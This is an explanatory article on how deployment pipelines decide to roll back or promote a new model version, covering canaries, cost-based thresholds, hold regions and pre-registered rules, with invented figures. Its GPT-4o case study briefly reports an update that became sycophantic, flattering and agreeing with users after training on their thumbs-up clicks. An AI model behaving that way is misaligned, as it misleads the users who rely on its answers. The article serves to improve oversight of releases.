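# Automatic rollback and promotion of deployed models: how to set unequal thresholds

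## How a model update is released, tested and withdrawn

Companies that offer a machine-learning model as a service replace it repeatedly. Engineers retrain the model on newer data, adjust its behaviour or fix a fault, and a deployment pipeline (the automated steps that carry software from developers to users) releases the new version. Some new versions turn out worse than the ones they replace, and automatic rollback protects against this. When measurements on live traffic cross a limit that the operator set beforehand, the pipeline withdraws the new version and restores the old one without waiting for human review. Automatic promotion makes the new version the standard one once its results are good enough.

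The pace of updates explains much of the interest in automation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a pipeline at Cursor, which makes a code editor, that can ship a new version of the company's coding model as often as every five hours. At that pace, a version can be replaced long before a week-long review would finish.

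The *candidate* is the new version under test, and the *incumbent* is the version the operator currently trusts to serve users. A *canary* is a limited release of the candidate to part of the traffic, while the incumbent serves the rest for comparison. *Promotion* makes the candidate the new incumbent. *Rollback* withdraws the candidate and restores the incumbent. A *guardrail metric* is a measure that a release need not improve but must not worsen beyond a stated margin. For example, a team that ships a model for its better answers may still require response times and crash rates to stay roughly where they were. The *source* is whatever supplied the change, such as a team, a data feed, an outside contributor, a training environment or another automated process.

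### One update, from training to withdrawal

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a useful example because OpenAI published an account of each step, including the mistakes. Engineers first fine-tuned a base model on responses written by people or other models. They then applied reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training shifts the model towards answers that score higher. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

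The finished candidate then went through offline evaluation, or tests away from users. OpenAI ran it on problem sets in mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety tests, and had in-house experts talk to it. The scores looked good. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the deployment process measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

Many teams add a shadow deployment at this point. The candidate receives a copy of live traffic and the system logs its answers, but users see only the incumbent's answers. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) reports that the games platform Roblox ran a shadow deployment for a week with a model that interprets search queries. The model answered half of the requests in under 200 milliseconds and 99 percent in under 400, with no failures.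 A shadow deployment can expose crashes, slow responses and large disagreements with the incumbent, but not how users react to the candidate, because they never see its output.

A canary release limits the harm a faulty model can do by sending it only a small share of the traffic. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter by Google engineers, gives the arithmetic. If a faulty candidate fails 20 percent of its requests and receives 5 percent of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent, compared with 20 percent if it received all the traffic. An increase this small can go unnoticed in the total, so engineers have to record the canary's results separately from the incumbent's. They also have to compare the two versions over the same hours, because comparing Monday after the release with Sunday before it mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the weekend.

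A canary is essentially an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions. In Roblox's first live stage, the new model and the existing system each served 10 percent of users for four days, with only one of the new model's functions switched on. The number of games per user that were found through search and played for more than a minimum time rose by 0.34 percent, a statistically significant gain. OpenAI ran a small A/B test on the GPT-4o candidate, and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

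If the canary shows no problems, operators usually widen the release in steps. Google advises them to watch for crashes and failed requests in the smallest stage and to add subtler measures as the share of traffic grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says full deployment should wait until the team has also tested rollback and monitoring.

OpenAI rolled out the update over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday the fault was clear. Staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every conversation) late that night, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. People made the decisions throughout, and automation probably would not have helped. The metrics in that A/B test favoured the candidate, so a rule based on them would not have fired.

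### The correct decisions and the errors

Each time new results arrive from a canary, the operator or the rule can promote the candidate, keep testing it or roll it back. The candidate is either sound, meaning no worse than the incumbent, or harmful.

| Decision | Candidate is sound | Candidate is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Promote | Correct promotion | Missed rollback: the fault reaches all users |
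| Keep testing | Correct while evidence is thin; after that, a sound candidate held too long | Missed rollback, limited to the canary's share of traffic |
| Roll back | False rollback | Correct rollback |

A team has to infer from measurements whether a candidate is good or bad. According to Google, a strict definition of acceptable behaviour rejects some good canaries, while a loose one lets some bad canaries through. More data would reduce both errors, but collecting it takes time, which delays the release of a good candidate. Google also strongly advises testing one candidate at a time, so a long test holds up every later candidate. A team that follows this advice and releases every day cannot let a canary run for a week. How much each of these errors matters depends on the product.

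Promoting a sound candidate that is only equal to the incumbent can mislead, even though it looks harmless. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a system that automates experiments on recommendation models, documents one such case, the "KEEP ratchet". A candidate looks better by chance, the system keeps it as the new baseline, and later candidates are compared with a baseline selected partly by luck. If this happens repeatedly, the log fills with apparent progress that nobody can reproduce.

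### Why a model is harder to judge than a program

Google's worked example has an easy verdict, because a program that fails a fifth of its requests is plainly broken. Models seldom fail so openly. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, traces the difficulty to an old assumption of software engineering, that code alone fixes what a system does. The behaviour of a learned system depends jointly on code, data and model, and its answers are right only some of the time, so "correct" has to mean that its scores fall within agreed limits. Alenezi calls the set of configurations that meet every limit the acceptance region, $A$. A gate, $V$, is a procedure that accepts or rejects a configuration $c$ on the strength of a finite sample, and it is statistically sound at level $\delta$ if

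$$\Pr[\,V(c)=\text{accept} \mid c \notin A\,] \le \delta.$$

Under this formula, a configuration that should fail passes with probability at most $\delta$. The formula limits only that error, so a gate that rejected every candidate would satisfy it but never release an improvement.

The evidence that a candidate is better than the incumbent can be weak. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, users accept 900 of 1,000 answers from the incumbent and 910 of 1,000 from the candidate. The candidate leads by 1 percentage point, but the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is about 1.3 points. Two identical models would show a gap of at least 1 point nearly half the time.

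True outcomes may also arrive late. A bank checking for fraud, for example, may learn only weeks afterwards whether a payment was honest. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) calculate measures that need true outcomes, such as accuracy, after that delay. Checks on the inputs alone, such as a test for a data feed that has frozen at one value, run in real time. At the default settings of their simulated pipeline, outcomes arrive 800 cases late and the two stages of the canary last about 3,700 cases, of which 1,600 are spent only waiting for outcomes. Meanwhile, the candidate continues to serve a fifth of the traffic in the first stage and all of it in the second.

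The baseline for comparison can also change. The incumbent can get worse without a new release as conditions drift away from the data it was trained on. A served model can also affect its successor. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions to whichever version is live, so a faulty version served for an afternoon may leave records that enter the next round of training, and restoring the old model does not remove them.

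### Where the practice comes from

In 1913 the Scottish physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed taking caged canaries into mines to detect dangerous gas, and software engineers later used the word "canary" for the small part of a service that receives a change first. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automated the judgement of whether a canary is working properly. By then the service (CAS) evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes a day, including new programs, configurations and data sets.

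CAS only evaluates changes. A separate rollout tool applies the change to part of the service, the canary, and sends CAS a description of the canary and of a comparison group. CAS fetches measurements for both, at least five minutes' worth in practice, and runs a series of checks, for instance whether the canary crashes significantly more often. It returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if the infrastructure was unavailable. One failed check fails the whole evaluation. The rollout tool then continues the rollout, reverses it or alerts a person. Google's engineers left out a confidence score because every rollout tool would have needed its own logic for acting on it.

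Davidovič and Beyer write that CAS probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, though its effect was very hard to measure. They also report that some users ignored a FAIL and pushed a broken release. CAS learned from past releases what counted as normal, so a user who kept retrying a dangerous change could shift that baseline until the checks no longer flagged the change.

Automatic rollback has since become an ordinary feature of release systems, including those for models. AWS's *Announcing new deployment guardrails for Amazon SageMaker Inference endpoints* (2021) introduced it, together with canary releases, to SageMaker, Amazon's model-hosting service. AWS's current documentation, *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production*, describes automatic rollback as one of SageMaker's built-in safeguards. SageMaker moves a small portion of traffic to the new model, monitors it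 for a "baking period", and moves the rest if no alarm goes off. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) lists promotion by metric and automated rollback triggers among the features of progressive-delivery systems, which are tools for staged release.

The operator still has to choose what the system monitors. According to AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring*, automatic rollback does nothing until someone sets up alarms, and the document's two sample alarms track request errors and response time, not the quality of the model's answers. One of them pools errors from the old and new machines, so a fault in the old version can end the release of a sound new one.

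### How much evidence each decision needs

When the evidence is unclear, Google allows a change to go forward, while Sadeghian and colleagues return to the incumbent. Google's CAS tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, and a change that shows no sign of harm can go forward without being shown to be an improvement. Sadeghian and colleagues roll a candidate back if its measured accuracy falls more than a fixed margin below the incumbent's, and they check for this repeatedly, without a significance test. To be promoted, the candidate must also reach a minimum score at the end of the second stage, computed on the cases in which exactly one of the two models was right. This minimum is low, since a candidate only as good as the incumbent would reach it about 16 percent of the time, but a candidate that falls between the two limits is still replaced by the incumbent. Other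 rules could keep such a candidate under test. The range of evidence too weak for either promotion or rollback is the *hold region*.

These precautions can make results worse. Sadeghian and colleagues found that removing the canary, and rollback with it, improved the net result on 11 of their 13 data streams when retraining was penalized no more than a single wrong prediction.

Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?*, a page from the company's experimentation software business, says that a false rollback wastes a team's time but does not harm users. It still suggests a stricter threshold for automatic rollback than for a flag to a human reviewer. Rollback would require a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were really equal) below 0.01, while a flag would require one below 0.05. The stricter threshold is meant to limit false alarms, because ten metrics,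 each tested at the 5 percent level, produce about one false alarm for every two rollouts. The advice compares rollback with human review, so a team could follow it and still require more evidence for promotion than for rollback.

Whoever writes the rules for a pipeline that acts without human review has to decide, before the results come in, how much evidence to require for promotion and for rollback, and what justifies a difference between the two.

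## Working out what each error costs

Rollback should often need less evidence than promotion, but this depends on a few quantities that a team can estimate, and it does not hold for all values of them. Engineers who want fast rollback usually compare the harm each mistake does. A false rollback makes users wait a little longer for an improvement, and the team can submit the same candidate again. Restoring the incumbent should bring few surprises, because the team has already watched it serve users. After a missed rollback, a harmful candidate goes on doing damage until somebody notices, and its output may also enter the data that trains the next version, so the harm has no obvious limit.

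### What Google and Amazon engineers advise

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, describes the practice at Google, where he worked on reliability. When engineers find or reasonably suspect an error in a new release, the releasing team "rolls back first and investigates the problem second". Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends the same order for any unexpected behaviour during a rollout, because it shortens the time to recovery. AWS's *Implement automatic rollbacks for failed deployments* goes further and puts relief for customers first, "even before identifying whether the new deployment is the cause of the issue". AWS accepts that a team following this advice will sometimes withdraw a sound release because a database happened to fail during the rollout.

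O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* compares two timelines of the same outage. If engineers apply a standard remedy at once, the harm to users stops and the investigation follows. If they investigate first, the harm lasts until they have found the cause, written a fix and released it. Automation applies the remedy even sooner. In the InfoQ interview *Clare Liguori on Automating Safe and “Hands-Off” Deployments at AWS*, the AWS engineer says that when a deployment causes a problem, the pipeline is usually already rolling it back by the time the on-call engineer logs in. Some harm still occurs because alarms often don't go off until 30 to 60 minutes after a deployment.

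Hilton supports his rule mostly by comparing rollback with "rolling forward", which means releasing a quick repair on top of the faulty version. An engineer who writes code while thousands of users see errors will probably make mistakes, and Google has often seen such repairs fail or make things worse. This is a good argument against hurried repairs, but it does not address rolling back a release that had no fault. Hilton also says the practice assumes that rollback is easy to perform and that staff trust it to be low-risk. Google makes false rollbacks less harmful in one respect by treating rollbacks as normal, so that nobody has to defend one.

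Neither Hilton nor the two company guides quantify the harm of a false rollback or define how much evidence makes a suspicion reasonable. Their examples are programs that return errors, slow down or run out of memory. If users accept a candidate's answers one percentage point less often, the suspicion is much weaker, and "roll back first" doesn't help much in deciding whether it is strong enough.

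The engineer mcfunley disagrees in *You can't have a rollback button*, arguing that people will press an easily reached button carelessly in an emergency. The essay instead recommends releasing new code switched off, then turning it on for a slowly growing share of requests, much as a canary does. This is an argument for making missed rollbacks less harmful.

### From costs to a threshold

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each possible truth. Let *p* be the probability that the candidate is harmful, given the canary results so far, *F* the cost of a false rollback, and *M* the cost of a missed one.

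Both costs are differences. *F* is the cost of rolling back a sound candidate compared with leaving it in service, and *M* is the cost of leaving a harmful candidate in service compared with rolling it back. Elkan shows how to avoid cost tables that make no economic sense. Charging the lost improvement to rollback and then crediting it again to promotion can easily produce such a table, and taking differences prevents this double counting. It also excludes past damage. Brooker (2022) points out in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that no rollback repairs data that a bad release has already corrupted, lost or leaked. *M* should therefore include only the damage that a rollback now would still prevent.

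A rollback costs *F* if the candidate is sound, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Leaving the candidate in service costs *M* if it is harmful, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Rollback is the cheaper choice when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

The dollar figures in the rest of this section are invented for illustration. Suppose a false rollback costs $2,000: $1,500 for a day without the improvement and $500 for an engineer's time. Suppose also that a typical fault costs $1,000 an hour and would run for 38 hours before staff noticed it on their own, so a missed rollback costs $38,000. The threshold is then 2,000 / (2,000 + 38,000), or 5 percent, and the pipeline should withdraw any candidate more likely than that to be harmful.

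A canary does not measure *p* directly. It produces data, and the team has to combine the data with what it knew beforehand. The likelihood ratio, *L*, says how many times more probable the observed data are if the candidate is harmful than if it is sound. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds of harm by *L* to give the new odds. If *q* is the proportion of candidates that are harmful before anyone looks at the data, the condition for rollback becomes

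$$L > \frac{1-q}{q}\times\frac{F}{M}.$$

The first factor is the prior odds of a sound candidate to a harmful one. If 5 percent of candidates are harmful, those odds are 19 to 1. Suppose the canary shows a drop in quality that half of all harmful candidates would produce, but only one sound candidate in twenty. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds of harm become 10 to 19, a probability of about 34 percent. Leaving the candidate in service then has an expected cost of about $13,100, compared with $1,300 for a rollback, so a good rule can withdraw a candidate even when it is probably sound.

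Rollback requires less evidence when misses cost more, and more evidence when harmful candidates are rarer. With these figures, a miss costs 19 times as much as a false rollback, but sound candidates outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1. The two factors in the condition therefore multiply to exactly 1, so the pipeline should roll back whenever the data favour harm, even slightly, and only then. People who argue for easy rollback from the cost ratio alone overlook how rare harmful candidates are.

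A team can estimate *q* from its own history. Google suggests basing canary setup on how often past canary evaluations failed rather than on hypothetical worst cases. But past failures include false rollbacks. If 5 percent of releases are harmful, a rule that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly withdraws 5 percent of sound releases will roll back 9.5 percent of all releases. A team that used this rollback rate as *q* would get nearly twice the true figure.

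### One thousand releases

Suppose a team makes 1,000 releases, of which 950 are sound and 50 harmful, and each canary produces a single score. Sound candidates score 0 on average and harmful ones 3.29, and the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that rolls back any candidate scoring above 1.645 withdraws 5 percent of the sound candidates and misses 5 percent of the harmful ones. If the team lowers the threshold to 1.28 with the same data, false rollbacks rise to 10 percent and misses fall to about 2.2 percent.

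| Invented example, *F* = $2,000 | Threshold 1.645 | Threshold 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| False rollbacks, of 950 sound releases | 47.5 | 95 |
| Missed rollbacks, of 50 harmful releases | 2.5 | about 1.1 |
| Total cost if *M* = $38,000 | $190,000 | about $232,000 |
| Total cost if *M* = $190,000 | $570,000 | about $400,000 |

At the lower *M*, the easier rollback rule loses money. It adds 47.5 false rollbacks, which cost $95,000, and prevents about 1.4 misses, which saves roughly $53,000. A miss costs as much as 19 false rollbacks, but the rule adds about 34 for each miss it prevents.

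If a faulty model's output also contaminates later training data, finding and repairing the damage raises the cost of a miss to $190,000, and the result changes. The same 1.4 misses now cost about $263,000, far more than the extra false rollbacks. The best threshold for this score would be even lower, at about 1.16. It would give 12.4 percent false rollbacks and 1.6 percent misses, at a total cost of about $391,000.

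At $190,000 per miss, the limit on *p* falls to about 1 percent. A new candidate with no data has a 5 percent chance of being harmful, which is above the limit. If the only choices were to serve it to everyone or withdraw it, the team would have to withdraw it unless the data favoured soundness by at least 5 to 1. With *M* this large, the team would therefore need evidence before promoting a candidate.

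A team will seldom know *M*, the cost of a miss, precisely. In this example the two thresholds cost the same when *M* is about $69,000, so a team that is confident its own *M* is much lower or much higher can choose between them without knowing the exact figure.

The table leaves out how people react to false alarms. Half of all rollbacks are false at the higher threshold and about two-thirds at the lower one, so an engineer who investigates a rollback at the lower threshold will usually find nothing wrong. Google warns that operators may disable or ignore a noisy canary process. If a team switched off rollback for all thousand releases, the 50 harmful ones would stay in service, at a cost of $9.5 million with contamination. The lower threshold saves about $170,000 with contamination, and an increase of only 2 percentage points in the chance that engineers switch off rollback would cancel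 that saving.

### Why a hold region needs a third option

In the calculations so far, the pipeline can only keep the candidate or withdraw it. Those two options are separated by one threshold, and unequal costs only move it up or down. Any result that doesn't trigger a rollback therefore leads to promotion. The low cost of a false rollback can justify a rule that triggers rollback easily, but it can't by itself justify a gap between the rollback and promotion rules.

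A gap appears when the pipeline can also hold the candidate in its canary and collect more data. Suppose another period of testing costs *D* in delay and running costs, does damage *E* to the canary's users if the candidate is harmful, and then reveals the truth. Real tests are less conclusive, but the simplification keeps the algebra short. Holding has an expected cost of *D* + *pE*. It is cheaper than both promotion and rollback when

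$$\frac{D}{M-E} < p < \frac{F-D}{F+E}.$$

This range is the hold region. The table below uses a testing period that costs $400 and a canary that receives 5 percent of the traffic, so *E* is 5 percent of *M*. As before, 5 percent of candidates are harmful and a false rollback costs $2,000.

| Invented example | *M* = $38,000 | *M* = $190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Promote if the probability of harm is below | 1.1% | 0.2% |
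| Roll back if it is above | 41% | 14% |
| Evidence needed to promote | about 5 to 1 for soundness | about 24 to 1 for soundness |
| Evidence needed to roll back | about 13 to 1 for harm | about 3 to 1 for harm |

In the right-hand column, rollback needs much weaker data than promotion, as people usually argue. In the left-hand column it needs stronger data, even though a miss still costs 19 times as much as a false rollback. A typical candidate starts with a 95 percent chance of being sound, so fairly modest data are enough to promote it, and waiting does little harm while only 5 percent of users are exposed. Whether rollback needs less evidence also depends on what "evidence" means. If it means the final probability, promotion is stricter in both columns, since it requires about 99 percent confidence or more that the candidate is sound. If it means the strength of the canary's data, the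 answer depends on *M*.

The share of traffic matters just as much. Once the candidate serves all users, testing it for another 38 hours has no advantage over leaving it in service, because everyone would be exposed to the fault for as long as staff would take to notice it anyway. The hold region disappears, and the rollback threshold in the left-hand column falls from 41 percent back to 5 percent. A pipeline that keeps one rollback threshold from the first canary stage to full release will therefore be too quick to roll back in the small stages or too slow in the large ones.

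If waiting had no cost, a pipeline could wait indefinitely. In their simulation, Sadeghian and colleagues assign a cost to every action, and a wrong prediction costs one unit. Besides retraining or rolling back, their system can alert an operator that something may be wrong while the current model continues to serve. By default, an alert costs 5 percent as much as retraining, to account for the reviewer's time, and a rollback costs 20 percent as much, because it requires deployment work but no new training. The researchers included the alert cost so that unlimited escalation would not be free.

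The pipeline also needs two thresholds if every switch between versions costs *S*, perhaps because servers restart slowly or users find the change confusing. When the candidate is serving, the pipeline should roll back if *p* exceeds (*F* + *S*) / (*F* + *M*). When the incumbent is serving, it should switch to the candidate only if *p* is below (*F* − *S*) / (*F* + *M*). With *S* at $500 and *M* at $38,000, the thresholds are 6.25 and 3.75 percent, and the pipeline should keep the current version when *p* is between them. This prevents it from switching back and forth on small changes in the data. But it also makes rollback slightly harder after a full release, because it favors whichever version is already running.

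### When a false rollback costs more

A false rollback does little harm only if the old version still works after the new one has run. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a release that starts compressing the data it stores, leaving files that the old version cannot read after a rollback. Klein, Betser and Monroe (2014), in *Making “Push on Green” a Reality*, report a worse case at Google, where returning to old software also meant returning to an old database, and the company lost the data in a new column that it needed for legal compliance. Amazon's engineers prepare for a rollback before every deployment to avoid such problems. If a team has not prepared, *F* has to include the chance that the rollback itself causes an outage.

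The harm caused by delay depends on how a team packages its releases. josvisser, a site reliability engineer (one who keeps a running service healthy), describes the first rollback in a website's ten-year history. The release contained the work of many engineers, who were furious that they had to wait a week for their changes to go live. Small, frequent releases greatly reduce this harm. The Google service that Klein and colleagues describe went from 12–20 releases a month in 2012 to 160 in 2014, which cut the average gap between releases from around two days to four and a half hours. If a sound candidate can go into the next release, its delay shrinks by the same factor.

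#### A stale incumbent

An incumbent that is losing accuracy as conditions drift costs money every day it runs without a sound replacement, just as a harmful candidate does, even though the incumbent is usually considered safe because the team knows it. Suppose the fresh candidate would save $1,500 a day and the team needs 30 days to get it through again after a false rollback. With $500 for the engineer's time, *F* is $45,500, which is more than the $38,000 cost of a miss. The pipeline should now roll back only if the probability of harm is above about 54 percent.

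Direct measurements of the harm done by stale models seem to be scarce. The simulation by Sadeghian and colleagues offers some indirect evidence, because it counts the errors an old model makes while a retrained one waits. Removing the canary and rollback usually improved the net result when the penalty for retraining was low. When that penalty equalled the penalty for one wrong prediction, the penalty for a rollback was only a fifth as large. Such a small penalty can hardly explain why the canary lowered the net result, so most of the loss probably came from extra errors by the outdated model. However, the experiment does not isolate false rollbacks, since the canary delays good retrained models as well as bad ones.

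Higher retraining costs made caution more attractive. On four of the 13 data streams, the full system with alerts and rollbacks beat three simpler policies: retraining whenever a detector reported a change, retraining on a schedule, and doing nothing. On each of those four, it won only within a limited range of retraining costs. On this evidence, caution is better suited to teams whose models are expensive to retrain than to teams that can replace them cheaply and often.

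#### A candidate that repairs a fault

Some candidates are meant to fix a dangerous incumbent. Brooker notes that speed matters most for security flaws, since an attacker may learn of a flaw at the same time as its owner. A false rollback of the fix restores a flaw that attackers may already know about. The same reasoning applies to an update that stops a model from giving harmful medical advice or revealing private records.

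Google's release policy already makes an exception of this kind. When a service has used up its error budget, the amount of failure the operator has agreed to tolerate over a period, the team stops making changes except for urgent security fixes and repairs that address the cause of the errors. Klein and colleagues want engineers to be able to override a failed check for a related reason, because sometimes the problem is real and the new release will fix it. An automatic rule that stops all releases when error rates are high would block that fix too.

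If restoring the flawed incumbent would cost $50,000 and a harmful repair would cost $38,000, the threshold rises to about 57 percent. If repairs are harmful as rarely as other releases, the data must favour harm by 25 to 1 to justify a rollback. But Hilton warns about repairs written under pressure, and if one in five of these is harmful, the required evidence falls to about 5 to 1. A security fix should therefore face a stricter rollback test than an ordinary release, but it should not be exempt. If both versions are dangerous, neither may be worth serving, and switching off the affected function while engineers work on a proper repair could be cheaper.

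If a candidate is a repair, the team has to record that before the release, along with how much harm the old fault is causing. Otherwise anyone whose release is about to fail has a reason to call it urgent.

#### Rollbacks so frequent that improvement stalls

The argument for easy rollback depends on a sound candidate getting through on a later attempt. If each attempt independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rolling back a sound candidate, that candidate needs 1.1 attempts on average. At 50 percent, it needs two. Two attempts may be tolerable for one release, but each extra attempt also delays the candidates behind it.

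Repeated attempts to release the same candidate are often not independent. Suppose a better model writes longer answers, and the rule rolls back any release that takes longer to respond. The candidate will fail every time, and *F* becomes the entire value of the improvement. If every promising change has this side effect, the rule will keep the current model in place indefinitely, even though each rollback looks like a small loss on its own.

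Resubmission also gives harmful candidates more chances to escape detection. A candidate with a 5 percent chance of escaping in one attempt has about a 14 percent chance of escaping at least once in three independent attempts. A team that relies on resubmission to limit the harm from false rollbacks will also miss more necessary rollbacks, unless it combines the evidence from all attempts.

For these reasons, teams should estimate *F* from records of what happened after earlier rollbacks. For each rolled-back candidate that later proved sound, they should measure how long it took for that candidate, or an equivalent one, to reach all users. If a team assumed a delay of one day and the recorded delay is a month, its *F* is far too low and its rule rolls back too easily. The records should also include candidates that nobody resubmitted, because leaving them out would understate *F* most in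 the teams that give up most often.

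## Choosing the metrics and fixing the rules in advance

A team can use estimates of *F* and *M* to decide roughly how cautious to be, but it must give the pipeline exact instructions. A *pre-registered rule* is a metric, threshold, comparison and action that the team fixes in writing before anyone sees the candidate's results. The idea comes from clinical trials, where, before enrolling patients, organisers register the outcome they will use to judge a drug.

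### What a rule contains

The metric needs a definition so exact that two engineers working separately would compute the same number. "Resolution rate" is too vague for a support model, because a customer who gives up might count as resolved. The team also has to specify the population (whose requests count), the comparison group, the data collection window, and the smallest sample on which it will act. It then sets the margin, the action that follows each result, who may override that action, and the date on which the rule expires. A rule without an expiry date keeps running after the product has changed and nobody remembers choosing the thresholds.

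The margin determines the minimum sample. Uber's system releases app features in stages and reverts a feature if a metric worsens by more than that metric's threshold. For one metric that averages about 0.8, Uber's engineers calculate that they need about 18,000 users, in both groups combined, to be 90 percent confident that a feature has not worsened the metric by more than 3 percent. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 1.5 percent would quadruple the sample to about 72,000 users.

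A margin also needs a direction and a unit. Uber's published formula tests the absolute value of the gap between the groups, so, read literally, it would also flag a large improvement. A 3 percent drop from a rate of 80 percent could mean a drop of 3 percentage points or, if the 3 percent is relative to the original rate, 2.4 percentage points.

LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off, counts a metric as regressed once the confidence interval for the difference between versions lies entirely on the worse side of zero. This rule allows no margin for small differences, so it is very strict on a busy service. With a million conversations per version and a resolution rate of 80 percent, a 95 percent interval would flag a drop of little more than a tenth of a percentage point. According to LaunchDarkly's documentation, the software also rolls back the new version if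 too few users encounter it during a step of the release, a case that teams easily forget.

Here is a complete rule for a shop's customer-support model. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the rule | Customer-support model (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Metric | Resolution rate: the share of customers who do not contact the shop again about the same problem within three days. The incumbent's rate is about 80 percent. |
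| Population | Customers who open a chat in English, counting only each customer's first chat and leaving out staff accounts |
| Comparison group | An equal number of customers, chosen at random, who get the incumbent over the same days |
| Window | Seven days of chats, then three days of waiting for outcomes |
| Minimum sample | 6,000 customers per version. If the canary has not reached this after 14 days, roll back. |
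| Margin | 1.5 percentage points below the incumbent |
| Early rollback | After the first 1,000 customers per version, roll back if requests for a human agent exceed the incumbent's by more than 5 points. |
| Rollback line | At the end of the window, roll back if the candidate's measured rate is more than 1.5 points below the incumbent's. |
| Promotion line | Promote only if the measured rate is less than 0.3 points below the incumbent's and no tester's written objection remains unanswered. |
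| Between the lines | Test for one more week, then refer the decision to the product lead. |
| Override | Anyone on duty may roll back. Only the head of support may cancel a rollback, and must record the reason before the candidate serves again. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the incumbent's rate leaves the range of 75 to 85 percent. After that the pipeline may still roll back but may not promote. |

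Both lines come from the same margin. With 6,000 customers per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.73 points. The rollback line takes the measured gap at face value. The promotion line adds an allowance for chance of 1.645 standard errors, or 1.2 points, so the team promotes only when it can be 95 percent confident that the true gap is smaller than 1.5. Results between the two lines fall in the hold region. If the team applies the two lines once, at the end of the window, it can expect these results:

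| Candidate's true resolution rate | Roll back | Hold | Promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points better than the incumbent's | under 0.1% | about 1% | 99% |
| Equal to the incumbent's | 2% | 32% | 66% |
| 1.5 points worse | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 3 points worse | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

A candidate exactly on the 1.5-point margin escapes rollback half the time, so the margin does not guarantee a rollback. If that is too lax for the team's own *F* and *M*, the team can move the rollback line closer to zero and accept more false rollbacks, or collect more data. The same lines are not valid for hourly checks, because repeated checks need a different kind of test.

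### Why the rule comes before the results

Even honest people who have spent months on a release will look for reasons to keep it. Suppose the support model's resolution rate falls by 2 points. Someone remembers that a courier was on strike that week. Someone else points out that customers gave the model higher ratings, or that the drop disappears without Saturday's data. Each remark may be true, but nobody would have looked for it if the rate had risen by 2 points.

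A team that chooses its metric after seeing the results can find apparent support for a candidate that is no better than the incumbent. Suppose the team tracks ten independent metrics and the candidate is no better on any of them. The chance that at least one shows a gain significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Fixing the rules in advance also saves time. At the earlier example's invented rate of $1,000 an hour, two days of discussion about a faulty model that serves everyone would cost $48,000, more than the whole cost of a missed rollback. The discussion is much cheaper while the candidate is in a small canary, so a team that wants room for judgement should use it at that stage.

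No team can foresee every fault when it fixes the rules in advance. A rule about resolution rates will not fire when a support model begins to insult customers in Portuguese. Teams therefore usually let people order a rollback at any time, but not cancel one without leaving a record. Meta's engineers allow manual rollbacks of this kind. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gradually withdraws input data from the company's ranking models. The system can pause or reverse the change automatically if metrics cross predefined limits, and operators can reverse it by hand when they see something abnormal.

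The costs in the previous section support treating the two overrides differently. A person who rolls back a sound candidate by mistake causes a loss of *F*, while one who wrongly cancels a rollback risks *M*. When *F* is larger than *M*, as with an urgent security fix, the costs no longer support this difference, and the rule should name someone who can cancel quickly. Even then, the team should record which line fired, who cancelled, why, and what happened afterwards, so that it can later count how often its cancellations were right.

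This answers only part of the objection, because human rollback depends on somebody noticing the fault, and by then the candidate has done some harm.

### Fixed limits or a concurrent control

The example rule compares the candidate with an incumbent that serves similar customers over the same days. Many teams instead use a fixed limit, such as rolling back if resolution falls below 75 percent, because it is simpler. Fixed limits need no control group and work even when the old version is no longer running.

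Fixed limits are a poor way to tell whether the candidate caused a drop, though. Suppose the shop's payment provider fails and half the customers write in about the same unsolvable problem. Resolution drops to 70 percent for both versions. The fixed limit triggers a rollback, which doesn't help, because the incumbent is doing just as badly. Comparing the candidate with a concurrent control removes most of the effect of shared events. It also catches faults that the fixed limit would miss, for example when resolution has been running at 85 percent and the candidate brings it down to 78.

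Comparing each candidate with the incumbent can also let small losses add up over many releases. Under the example rule, a candidate that is truly half a point worse has about a 39 percent chance of promotion. Ten such promotions would lower performance by five points in all, even though each candidate looked nearly equal to the one before it. The team can detect this decline by setting a fixed floor or by keeping an old version running on a little traffic as a permanent reference.

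The two groups can also affect each other. If a candidate sends more customers to human agents, the queue grows for everyone, including customers who started with the incumbent. Both resolution rates fall, so the gap between them understates the damage.

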